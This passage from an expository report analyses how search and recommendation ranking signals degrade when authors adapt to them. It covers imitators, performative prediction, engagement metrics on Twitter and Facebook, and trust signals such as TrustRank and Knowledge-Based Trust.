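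| Cut-off | Ordinary pages above it | Imitators above it | Imitators' share | Average quality | Average quality without imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78 | 9.8 | 11% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 17 | 9.2 | 35% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 77% | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 96% | 0.6 | 2.7 |

The counts are expected values. Imitators are 1% of all pages but about 35% of those scoring above 3 and 96% of those above 5, so raising the cut-off increases their share. An engineer who responded to complaints by raising the cut-off from 3 to 4 would make the results worse. Average quality rises again at even higher cut-offs because better imitators score higher than worse ones, but only two or three pages score above 6.

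A general audit could easily miss the imitators, because they lower the correlation between score and quality across all 1,000 pages only from 0.71 to 0.67. To find them, engineers have to examine the top results separately, using a measure of quality that the imitators have not also inflated.

### Retraining on pages that have changed

A search company can respond by retraining the model on current pages and labels. If bylines no longer indicate expertise, their weight will fall. But authors will then change their pages again to suit the new weights.

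Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this loop. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data it is meant to predict, as when a bank charges a borrower more because it expects a default and the higher payments help to cause one. Strategic classification is a special case. If θ stands for a model's weights, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. Retraining then follows the rule

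θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest expected loss on data from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if its weights are the best ones for the data that its deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

In an invented example, engineers first train on pages whose authors know nothing of the model, and the best weight for bylines is 1. Each unit of weight then attracts enough false bylines to lower the best weight at the next training by 0.5:

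new weight = 1 − 0.5 × old weight

The weight on bylines goes from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.75, 0.63 and 0.69, and settles at 0.67. If imitators respond more strongly, with a coefficient of 1.2 instead of 0.5, the weight never settles. A weight of 1 attracts so many false bylines that the next model gives bylines no weight. Imitators then stop faking them, bylines become informative again, and the next model restores the weight to 1.

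Perdomo and colleagues proved when retraining settles in general. It converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε limits how far the data move for a given change in the weights, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the loss's slope changes. They also constructed cases in which retraining never converges once any of their assumptions fails. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to many more problems by linking stability to the regret of a learning algorithm, which is how much worse it does than the best fixed choice in hindsight.

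A stable model can still be of little use, though. In the earlier example where most non-experts added a byline, the chance that a byline meant an expert fell from 69% to 22%. A retrained model would estimate the 22% correctly, but bylines would no longer be a good way to find experts. Perdomo and colleagues proved that under certain conditions a stable model is close to the best available one, but even the best may be poor if imitators have made every feature uninformative.

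They also assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. But when a search engine stops rewarding bylines, few site owners will delete the false ones, so the signal may not recover as it does in the example.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. In his model, the outcome for an item, such as the number of clicks on a page, averages

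a × q + b × f

where q is a lasting signal such as the page's quality, f is the model's current prediction and b is the strength of the feedback. Clicks depend on the prediction because pages with high predictions appear higher up. If engineers add a penalty δ on large predictions, each retraining gives

new f = (a × q + b × f) / (1 + δ)

With a = 1, b = 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit. A penalty of 1 makes them settle at 2q, which puts the pages in the right order even though the feedback is stronger than the effect of quality.

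Pages may not rank in order of quality if the feedback differs between them. Hardt's formula for this case gives a famous site with a quality of 1 and a feedback of 1.5 a final prediction of 2. An unknown site with a quality of 1.5 and a feedback of 0.5 gets a prediction of 1, so it ranks below the famous site.

Imitation is a more basic problem. Hardt lets the mix of pages change freely but assumes that the lasting signal stays the same for pages with the same features. Imitators break that assumption by giving poor pages the features of good ones. The lasting signal in clicks may also not reflect trustworthiness, since a misleading headline can attract people for years.

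### Contests between authors

Researchers have also watched real authors respond to a ranking. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) ran an eight-round contest with 31 queries among 52 students on an information retrieval course. Each student wrote a plain text of up to 150 words for each of three queries, normally competing against four others. Everyone started from the same example of a relevant document. After each round, the students saw the ranking and their rivals' texts and could revise their own. Higher rankings earned a better course grade.

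The students did not know how the ranking model worked or which features it used. They could copy parts of other documents, but the organisers ranked outright duplicates last. The organisers also penalised documents that human annotators found to be stuffed with keywords.

Raifer and colleagues found that losers copied winners. In documents that lost at least four rounds in a row before winning, measurable features moved steadily towards those of earlier winners, whether they had started higher or lower. Winning texts contained a growing share of the query's words and became more repetitive, although the researchers had included varied wording in the ranking model as a sign of quality. Competition was close, with the most successful student winning 11 of a possible 24 matches and most students able to hold first place for no more than three rounds.

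Raifer and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which of the previous losers would take first place, using only the changes in the texts. It was right for 88% of documents, compared with 75% for a rule that predicted every document would lose. They also proved that copying the winner is a sensible strategy for an author who knows only that each feature has some best value for the ranking, because moving towards the winner keeps the author's possible regret as low as possible.

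Keeping a ranking formula secret is therefore a weak defence when authors can see the results. But the contest covered only short texts, with no links, clicks or site reputation, so it does not show how quickly authors can copy signals that other people control.

Later researchers have varied the contest. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) notes that Goren and colleagues studied in 2018 how robust rankings are to adversarial changes that authors make to their documents. In *Competitive Retrieval*, Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) found that authors had more difficulty improving their rankings when they competed on several queries at once. The researchers also proved that such a contest need not have an equilibrium, a state in which no author can gain by being the only one to change a document, so the revisions may never stop. In *Search results diversification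 in competitive search*, Mordo, Reinman and colleagues (2025) studied ranking functions that also reward variety among the results, which should make a close copy of the winner less valuable.

### When the most relevant page should not always come first

Most search engines sort pages by how likely they are to be relevant, a policy called the probability ranking principle. This is the best policy for a fixed set of pages, under certain conditions. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) proved in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* that it can be suboptimal once authors choose what to write in response to the ranking.

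This invented example uses their model. Of every 100 searches, 70 are about flu and 30 are about shingles. Two equally skilled publishers each write one page about flu, shingles or both. Each searcher reads only the top result. A page about only the disease they searched for is worth 1 to them, and a page about both is worth 0.9. The publisher of the page they read earns the same amount.

If the engine always puts a dedicated page ahead of a combined one, both publishers write about flu. Each comes first in half the flu searches and earns 35. Switching to shingles would earn 30, and a combined page would earn 27, because it would lose every flu search to the other publisher. Searchers get a total value of 70, and those who ask about shingles find nothing.

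Suppose the engine instead picks at random among pages that cover the topic. Two publishers with combined pages earn 45 each, and either would fall to 35 by switching to flu alone. The total value to searchers rises to 90. Each flu search gives a slightly worse result than it could, but shingles searches now return a page.

Ben Basat and colleagues measure the loss by the price of anarchy, which is the best possible total value divided by the value in the worst equilibrium. In the example, it falls from 1.43 to 1.11. They also found that the usual principle is still the best choice by this measure in some cases, such as when two equally skilled publishers can each cover only one topic. The principle can fail when publishers may combine topics, as in the example, or when they write better on some topics than on others.

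The model involves no deception, because it assumes that whatever benefits the publisher also benefits the reader. With imitators present, a random choice would sometimes rank a worse page above a better one. Still, the proof shows that the standard practice of training a ranking model on a fixed collection of pages may optimise for the wrong goal even if every author is honest.

### A year of product searches

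*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed public measurement of these effects on live search engines. It covers product reviews because many contain affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader clicks or buys. Such a site profits from readers' trust, and readers trust it more when it ranks highly, whether or not anyone has tested the product.

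The researchers compiled 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", and collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They first did this in August 2022, then repeated it about every two weeks from late October until September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that applies the old word-matching formula BM25 to a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages.

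| | Google, via Startpage | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Results that look like reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% |
| Share of the most frequent sites that were spam | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

Only about 2% of pages in the whole collection had affiliate links. By these counts, the share of search results with affiliate links was below half on every engine, although according to the study's abstract a majority of search results use affiliate marketing.

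Pages nearer the top had more affiliate links on average, and their text was longer, simpler and more repetitive. The correlation between rank and the average number of affiliate links at each of the 20 positions was almost perfect, at −0.99. However, Bevendorff and colleagues stress that these features cannot predict where an individual page will rank.

Over the year, spam sites often vanished from the results after one of Google's ranking updates, and pages with many affiliate links then slowly recovered until the next update. A pair of updates in August and September 2022 had the largest effect. Bing made the largest single improvement, cutting the number of affiliate links on its most heavily linked pages by almost 70% between February and August 2023. The vocabulary of the results became less varied on all the search engines.

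News coverage simplified the study's findings. 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* presented the study as confirmation of a decline. Search Engine Roundtable objected that a similar headline in Mashable did not match the findings, and Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* pointed to the researchers' statement that Google's results "seem to have improved" to some extent. The researchers were referring to the amount of affiliate spam. An opinion article in Times Higher Education unsympathetically summarised Google's reply as a claim to be doing a little better than other search engines.

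Google's results contained less spam than Bing's or DuckDuckGo's, but all three engines returned more spam than ChatNoir. The comparison with ChatNoir has problems, though. ChatNoir found fewer reviews of any kind, so it had fewer chances to return a bad one. Its collection is also smaller, and hardly anybody designs pages for it.

The study covers one profitable type of query, and nobody checked whether the recommended products were any good. Affiliate links are a weak proxy for low quality, since honest reviewers use them too. The two researchers who sorted the most frequent sites into types agreed on only 76% of them, partly because magazines and content farms had become hard to tell apart. Medical searches might look different. Bevendorff and colleagues cite a user study by Schultheiß and colleagues in which people saw less expertise in medical web pages that were more heavily optimised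 for search.

These measurements end before Google's 2024 rules on expired domains and before Brown Brothers Media reached the top of Google News. No follow-up appears to have extended them into 2025 or 2026.

### Separating the ranking from the web

Even a longer series of measurements would leave the cause of any decline uncertain. Search results can get worse because authors have learned to exploit the ranking model, because engineers have made the model worse, or because there is less good material to find. A newspaper that used to test products may have closed or put its reviews behind a paywall, and people who once blogged about their purchases may now make videos. Raifer and colleagues note that a search engine's index, formula and users change at the same time, which is why they studied students instead of search logs.

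A search company could separate some of these causes by keeping old pages and old versions of its model. For example, raters might give the top results an average of 60 out of 100 when the old model ranks old pages, 45 when it ranks new pages, and 55 when the new model ranks new pages. The public would see a drop of 5 points, which combines a loss of 15 from changes in the pages with a gain of 10 from better ranking.

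The 15-point loss still includes both authors' responses and every other change to the web. To separate the two, the company could rank both sets of pages by a method that no author tries to satisfy. If that method's results fell by only 5 points, the other 10 would probably be due to authors adapting to the old model. ChatNoir is close to such a method, but its collection does not change, so it cannot show a trend. Authors who repeat a query's words to rank well on Google also raise their pages' scores under any formula that matches words.

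## How engagement measures degrade in recommender systems

A recommender system, such as the one behind the home feed on X, Facebook or YouTube, usually has to infer what people want from their past behavior, whereas a search engine can compare a page with a query. Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, which is the chance that someone will click, like, reply, share or keep watching.

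Engagement is a proxy for what people value, and it can fail in two ways. It may favour the wrong posts from the start, even when their authors know nothing about the ranking, or it may work reasonably well until authors adapt to it.

### How predictions become a score

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, about 42 million daily users of X write some 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred. The recommender removes clearly illegal posts, selects a set of candidates and ranks them. To rank them, it predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions and adds up the predictions:

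score = w₁ P(like) + w₂ P(reply) + w₃ P(share) + …

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the typical core of a ranking formula, which often has hundreds of other terms. The paper came out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms.

The ranking of posts depends on the weight given to each kind of engagement. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For an insulting political post, the chances are 4% and 1%. If likes have a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 27, the photo scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.235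 and the political post scores 0.04 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.31. The political post ranks higher, even if the user would reply only to complain about it.

Platforms have a commercial reason to rank this way. In 2020 experiments, people whose feeds were switched to roughly chronological order spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months.

### Why counting clicks can hide what people value

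Engagement can mislead even when nobody manipulates it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a user who repeatedly visits a platform and is offered two items each time. The user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth about 1 to everyone, and picking neither is worth 0 on average. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small share p of users, the fans, and −1 to everyone else. If one user in 1,000 is a fan, niche items are worth 999 to that person. Each item's appeal also varies randomly, so users do not always pick the type they generally prefer.

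A user who sees two popular items picks one of them 84% of the time. A fan who sees a niche item picks it almost every time, which adds only 16 percentage points of engagement. The gain is small because a click on an item worth 999 to the user counts the same as a click on an item worth 1. When a niche item replaces one of the two popular ones, users who aren't fans pick something only 76% of the time, down from 84%. Besbes and colleagues proved that if fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items, and so never finds out who the fans are.

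The proposed alternative is to start by offering each user one popular and one niche item. The platform keeps offering this mix until the user's choices lower the probability that they are a fan of niche items below its starting value, then offers only popular items. Users who are not fans pass over the niche item 91% of the time, so the platform usually switches them after one visit.

How much engagement the platform loses depends on how much it values later visits. If it values only the current visit, the mix reduces engagement by 10.6% and raises average utility, the value people get, by 29.3%. If it values each visit 99% as much as the one before, engagement falls by 0.12% and utility rises by 53.4%.

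But all of that gain goes to the fans, and the model assumes that niche items are worth more to each fan when there are fewer fans. If there were a limit to how much anyone could enjoy an item, the average gain would disappear as fans became rarer. The method also relies on people recognising value when they choose. Someone who prefers a persuasive false article to a sound medical one would teach the platform to recommend more false articles.

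### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Researchers can test for a mismatch on a real platform by asking people about the posts it selects for them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users this way in February 2023. At the time, Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes.

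A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking chose for each participant. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary.

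| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

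Participants slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Both feeds reflected the accounts participants had chosen to follow, so those choices alone cannot explain the extra anger.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's selection. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side, and the fall in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Asking people what they want therefore has its own bias, toward their political side. The test was also limited to those few tweets per person, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, and the participants were younger and more Democratic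 than Twitter users in general.

Epstein and colleagues found a similar mismatch on X in September and October 2024. They compared what 715 American users said they valued, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in the posts available to them, but −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted. Likes and reposts generally matched people's values, while replies matched them much less well. The researchers suggest that people reply to posts they object to and are then shown more of them. This explanation is plausible but rests on few data, because only 149 participants supplied usable engagement events and replies made up 6.8% of engagement.

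Neither study measured whether sources were trustworthy. The closest evidence on X comes from an experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026). They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). People who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more. Nature Asia reports that this feed also demoted traditional news outlets, though traditional outlets are not always reliable.

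A platform can avoid this effect by combining engagement with other measures in its ranking. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed increased the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the platforms' normal ranking included measures of quality as well as engagement.

### When creators adapt to the measure

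All these comparisons use posts that already exist. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, ask what creators will produce once they know that engagement decides who gets seen. A creator can raise engagement through quality, q, or through gaming, g, such as a sensational headline. In their simplest example:

engagement = q + g

benefit to the user = q − g/t + α

cost to the creator = q + γg

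Here t is the user's tolerance for gaming, α is the benefit of a post with no effort put into quality or gaming, and γ is the cost of gaming relative to quality. The platform shows the post with the highest engagement, excluding any that would leave the user worse off than seeing nothing. The creator of that post earns 1.

Suppose there are two creators, gaming is free, and t and α are both 1. Each creator adds gaming until the user's benefit falls to zero, since this raises engagement. They then compete only on quality. If one always chose the same quality, the other could win by choosing a slightly higher one, so at equilibrium each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1. A quality of 0.6 wins 60% of the time and costs 0.6, so it breaks even, as does every other quality in that range.

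The results below are averages for the post the user sees. Under random ranking, neither creator has a reason to make any effort.

| Ranking rule | Quality | Gaming | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality, if the platform could measure it | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Engagement ranking produces better work than random ranking, but gaming cancels all of the benefit to users. Immorlica and colleagues proved that users do worse under engagement ranking than under random ranking whenever they all have the same tolerance for gaming and α is positive. When users' tolerance varies, either ranking can be better for them.

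Another of their results suggests that publishing a ranking formula could improve the quality of posts without helping users. When gaming takes more effort, creators have less left for quality, so a platform might improve quality by making its formula easier to game. In the example above, making gaming harder by raising γ from 0 to 0.5 reduces the average quality of the post shown from 0.67 to 0.14. But it raises the user's average benefit from 0 to 0.08, because some posts now contain less gaming than the user would tolerate.

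The model also predicts that better posts will contain more gaming, because users put up with clickbait only if the post is good enough. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on data from the Twitter audit and found a correlation of 0.13 between a tweet's anger and its likes in the engagement feed. However, they used likes to measure quality, and likes are a form of engagement, so an angry tweet may get more of them without being any better.

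Creators may also make too little effort because the platform learns slowly. In the model of Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, a platform recommends creators according to the quality of their past work. It responds to new information at a learning rate η, which standard methods keep small or reduce over time. Good work today then does little for a creator's chances tomorrow. At equilibrium, effort is no greater than

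(ηβ / (1 − β))^(1/(c − 1))

where β is the value a creator places on a reward in the next round compared with one now, and c sets how steeply costs rise with effort. With β = 0.9 and c = 2, the limit is 9η. If η is 1/√t in round t, effort cannot exceed about 0.9 after 100 rounds or 0.09 after 10,000. No creator in this model cheats. They simply stop trying.

Hu and colleagues propose that the platform stop recommending any creator whose work falls below a set quality. With two creators and the same values of β and c, a threshold just under 0.67 keeps both at that level until the last round. If the threshold is too high, creators would rather accept the ban than do the work. The platform also has to observe the quality of each piece after it appears. If it observed only engagement, it could ban careful creators and keep sensational ones.

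Both models assume that audiences can judge content better than many actually can. Immorlica and colleagues assume that users can judge quality and gaming before they decide whether to look. Patients often cannot judge the quality of a video about a drug even after watching it, so the creator has less reason to get the facts right.

### Who can distort engagement and who can distort credentials

Unlike credentials, which authors supply themselves, engagement comes from the audience, so an author can raise it only by getting other people to act or by faking their actions. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes attempts to game platforms with fake clicks and followers, and marketplaces that sell followers and reviews.

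Real users can also distort engagement unintentionally. A small share of users often accounts for most of the activity on a platform, so their habits have an outsized effect on what everyone else sees. Removing fake accounts would not change this. A platform could in principle expose a false medical degree by checking a register, but an angry reply from a real person is genuine engagement, so checking its authenticity would not filter it out.

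Some imitators pose as members of a community to attract engagement from its real members. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They relied mainly on reposting material that had already attracted a lot of engagement.

Ranking articles on both credentials and engagement makes imitation harder only if few authors can achieve both. Brown Brothers Media's articles used invented experts and headlines written to provoke emotion, so they could have scored well on both measures.

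### How platforms changed their objectives

In 2012, YouTube switched from measuring engagement by clicks alone to combining clicks with watch time. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell at first but that more people kept using the site in the long run. Viewers decide whether to click based on the title and picture, but how long they watch also depends on the video itself.

Google said at the time that more viewing "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer whom Thomas and Uminsky cite, says that watch time also rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who came to believe that other media were lying kept watching YouTube. This is only one person's account, but it fits the model of gaming, because a creator can hold people's attention with or without a good video.

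YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers what they thought of a video. Few people answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict everyone else's answers and used the predictions in ranking. Creators cannot easily fill in the surveys themselves, because the platform chooses whom to ask. But the predictions can be weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in actual answers.

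In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, giving more weight to comments and shares. In 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. In Facebook's own earlier surveys, users were more likely to call posts with very high reach "bad for the world" than the average post, and less likely to call them good for it.

Short tests can miss the harm from a bad measure. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules, such as penalties for clickbait. After a month they were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. At YouTube, watch time was down 0.5% three weeks after the company demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Platforms typically test a new feature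 for one or two weeks before launch, so in both cases an ordinary test would have favoured the worse content.

### Field experiments with other objectives

Researchers can now change people's feeds without a platform's help by using a browser extension that reorders posts before the user sees them. In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used one to demote hostile partisan posts on X for ten days. American participants normally rated their own party more warmly than the other on a scale from 0 to 100, and the new feed narrowed the gap by about 2.1 points.

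Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same approach for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives:

- Promote constructive posts, such as those that show curiosity or compassion.
- Promote constructive posts and also demote insults and outrage.
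- Replace some political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes about the parties.
- Replace some political posts with ones that both Democrats and Republicans would probably value.
- Add posts from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views.

Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap in party feelings by about 1.5 points. The effect was significant at the 5% level, which is modest evidence in a study with ten main outcomes. But the estimates for all five feeds were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size.

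Average daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. X's normal ranking was therefore not maximizing the time participants spent there. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD.

The feed with added news is the closest of the five to ranking by trust. It reduced polarisation by 0.044 SD, one of the two clearest effects, but did not significantly improve people's knowledge of the news. It also had one of the largest negative effects on users' experience, at −0.068 SD. A platform that judged the change by user satisfaction might well have dropped it.

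The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so changing the platform itself could have a larger effect. Stray and colleagues also expect creators to write more constructively if a platform rewards it for everyone. However, most of their feeds used language models to identify suitable posts, and creators had little reason to write for those models during the experiment. If a platform adopted such a feed, some creators would learn to sound curious and compassionate.

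## Trust signals that are harder to imitate

A trust signal separates genuine sources from imitators only if it is harder for imitators to produce. Most defences therefore rely on evidence that authors do not control, such as links from reputable sites, agreement with known facts, public opinion or professional registers. Search companies also hide some of their signals. Imitators can attack all of these defences, and several of them also put honest sources that are not yet known at a disadvantage.

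### Trust passed along links

Good pages seldom link to bad ones, because their authors have little reason to. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, built a ranking method on this observation. An expert checks a small number of sites by hand, and the good ones become seeds. Seeds pass trust to the sites they link to, which pass some of it on in turn:

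t(p) = α × [sum of t(q)/ω(q) over all sites q that link to p] + (1 − α) × d(p)

Here t(p) is the trust of site p, ω(q) is the number of sites that q links to, and α, set at 0.85, makes trust fade with distance. The seeds split a total starting value d of 1 equally, and every other site starts with 0. The formula divides by ω(q) because people usually choose links less carefully when they list hundreds of them.

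PageRank uses the same formula as TrustRank but gives every site an equal starting value. Someone who creates 10,000 sites therefore creates some PageRank to pass on, but no TrustRank.

Suppose a medical institute is the only seed, and it links only to a patients' forum, which has no outgoing links. A shop that sells fake pills has thousands of incoming links, all from worthless sites its owner set up. The owner then posts a link to the shop on the forum.

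| Site | Trust before the post | Trust after the post |
|---|---|---|
| Medical institute | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Patients' forum | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Pill shop | 0 | 0.11 |

The shop gained no trust from its own network, but one link from the forum gave it nearly as much trust as the forum has. If the forum had also linked to 99 other sites, the shop would have received only 0.001.

The forum's score did not change, so under this formula a reputable site can also sell links without losing trust. A later method, Anti-Trust Rank, follows links backwards from known spam and lowers the standing of sites close to it. That would discourage selling links, but it would also penalise a forum whose moderators were slow to delete a spam post.

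Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on the 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed in August 2003. They checked 1,250 candidate sites by hand and kept 178 as seeds. A clearly identifiable organisation, such as a government body, university or company, controlled each seed's content, which made the site less likely to deteriorate soon.

They then examined 748 other sites, 135 of which were spam, and sorted them into 20 groups by score. Nearly a fifth of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups contained almost none. The advantage was small across the top ten TrustRank groups, where 86% of the sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. One of the researchers judged all the sites himself, looking for attempts to deceive search engines, not for false claims.

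Spammers also set up what the researchers call honey pots, which are useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to spam. People link to the manuals, and the hidden links pass that trust on to the spam. Buying an established site, as Brown Brothers Media did, is simpler still, because the trusted links come with it.

TrustRank gave a score of zero to about 13 million of the sites, or 43%, because they had no incoming links, whether they were honest or not. Gyöngyi and colleagues did not consider this critical, since such sites rank low anyway, but it means a new specialist site gets no help from the method until a trusted site links to it. Google may have a similar problem, because in 2025 the Google engineer HJ Kim described PageRank as a measure of distance from a known good source, which is closer to TrustRank than to the original PageRank formula.

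### Checking the facts on a page

An obscure site can still be accurate. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) proposed scoring sites on the accuracy of their facts instead of their links. They used 16 programs to extract simple statements from web pages, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). A site's score is the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct.

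Nobody knows in advance which statements are true or which sites are accurate, so the method estimates both together:

1. Assume that every site is right 80% of the time.
2. For each fact, work out how probable each value is from the sites that state it, giving accurate sites more weight.
3. Set each site's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it states.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

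The weights come from a simple model in which a site with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A and each of n false values with probability (1 − A)/n. Every value starts with a weight of 1, and each site that gives a value multiplies that value's weight by nA/(1 − A), which is 40 when A is 0.8 and there are ten false values. If two such sites give Obama's nationality as American and one gives it as Kenyan, the weights are 1,600 for American, 40 for Kenyan and 1 for each of the nine other values. American then has a probability of 97%, and the third site's estimated accuracy falls.

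The extraction programs make far more mistakes than the sites do. In one of the paper's illustrations, four pages state that Obama is American, two state that he is Kenyan and two do not mention his nationality. Five programs read the pages, and their errors produce 12 readings for each country. The full method avoids a tie by estimating each program's reliability and giving less weight to the unreliable ones.

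Dong and colleagues applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted statements and scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. In a random sample of 2,000 sites, the scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

The researchers had no independent ratings of site quality, so they checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand. They judged 85 trustworthy, meaning that the site's facts were not trivial and at least nine of ten sampled facts were correct, correctly extracted and relevant to the site's subject. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the method can find accurate sites that link-based ranking misses. It does not show how many accurate sites the method missed, because nobody checked low-scoring sites in the same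 way.

Copying is the most serious weakness. The calculation treats sites as independent. In the example above, an imitator could therefore raise the weight for Kenyan to 64,000 and its probability to 98% by putting up two more sites calling Obama Kenyan. Starting from facts in a trusted database, as the researchers did in some tests, makes this harder, but they acknowledged that detecting copies among billions of sources was unsolved.

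An imitator can also pad a site with easy facts. Twelve of the 100 sites the researchers checked had too few non-trivial facts. One example is a site about Hindi films whose facts are mostly that the films are in Hindi. A health site could copy 95 correct facts about the names and discovery dates of diseases, add five false claims about treatment, and still be 95% accurate.

The method also assumes that each fact has a single true value. This works well for a date of birth but not for a disputed question, such as whether a new treatment is worth its side effects. A specialist who disagreed with most other sites on such a question would lose points even if later research proved the specialist right.

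Honest new sites do better under this method than under TrustRank because they need neither fame nor links, and stating few facts does not lower a site's score. But a site needed at least five reliably extracted statements to get a score, and only about a fifth of the 26 million websites in the data had that many.

### Ratings by the public

Platforms can also ask ordinary people which sources they trust. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, had nearly 2,000 Americans rate 60 news sites, some mainstream, some highly partisan and some that published fake news. Democrats and Republicans disagreed a good deal, but both trusted mainstream sites more than the others. When the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

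The sites differed enormously in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, so the result is weak evidence about whether the public could rank two serious medical sites correctly. The ratings also became much less useful when Pennycook and Rand excluded people who did not know the site they were rating. Much of the crowd's success therefore came from distrusting unfamiliar names, which is a reasonable habit but puts every honest new site at a disadvantage.

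Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the Crowd Game the Algorithm?*, tested whether people rate sites differently when they know that their answers matter. They told half of 984 Americans that their ratings would inform the ranking of social media posts. This half gave slightly more polarised ratings than the other half, but distinguished mainstream sites from the rest just as well.

The experiment tested whether ordinary people acting alone would cheat when a researcher asked for their opinion once. An organised campaign has more to gain and can use many accounts. A platform can limit the damage by choosing raters at random instead of letting anyone vote. A group of 1,000 activists among 100 million users would then supply about one rating in 100,000.

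Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, does accept volunteers. They write notes that add context to posts, and they rate each other's notes. X's published formula predicts each rating as

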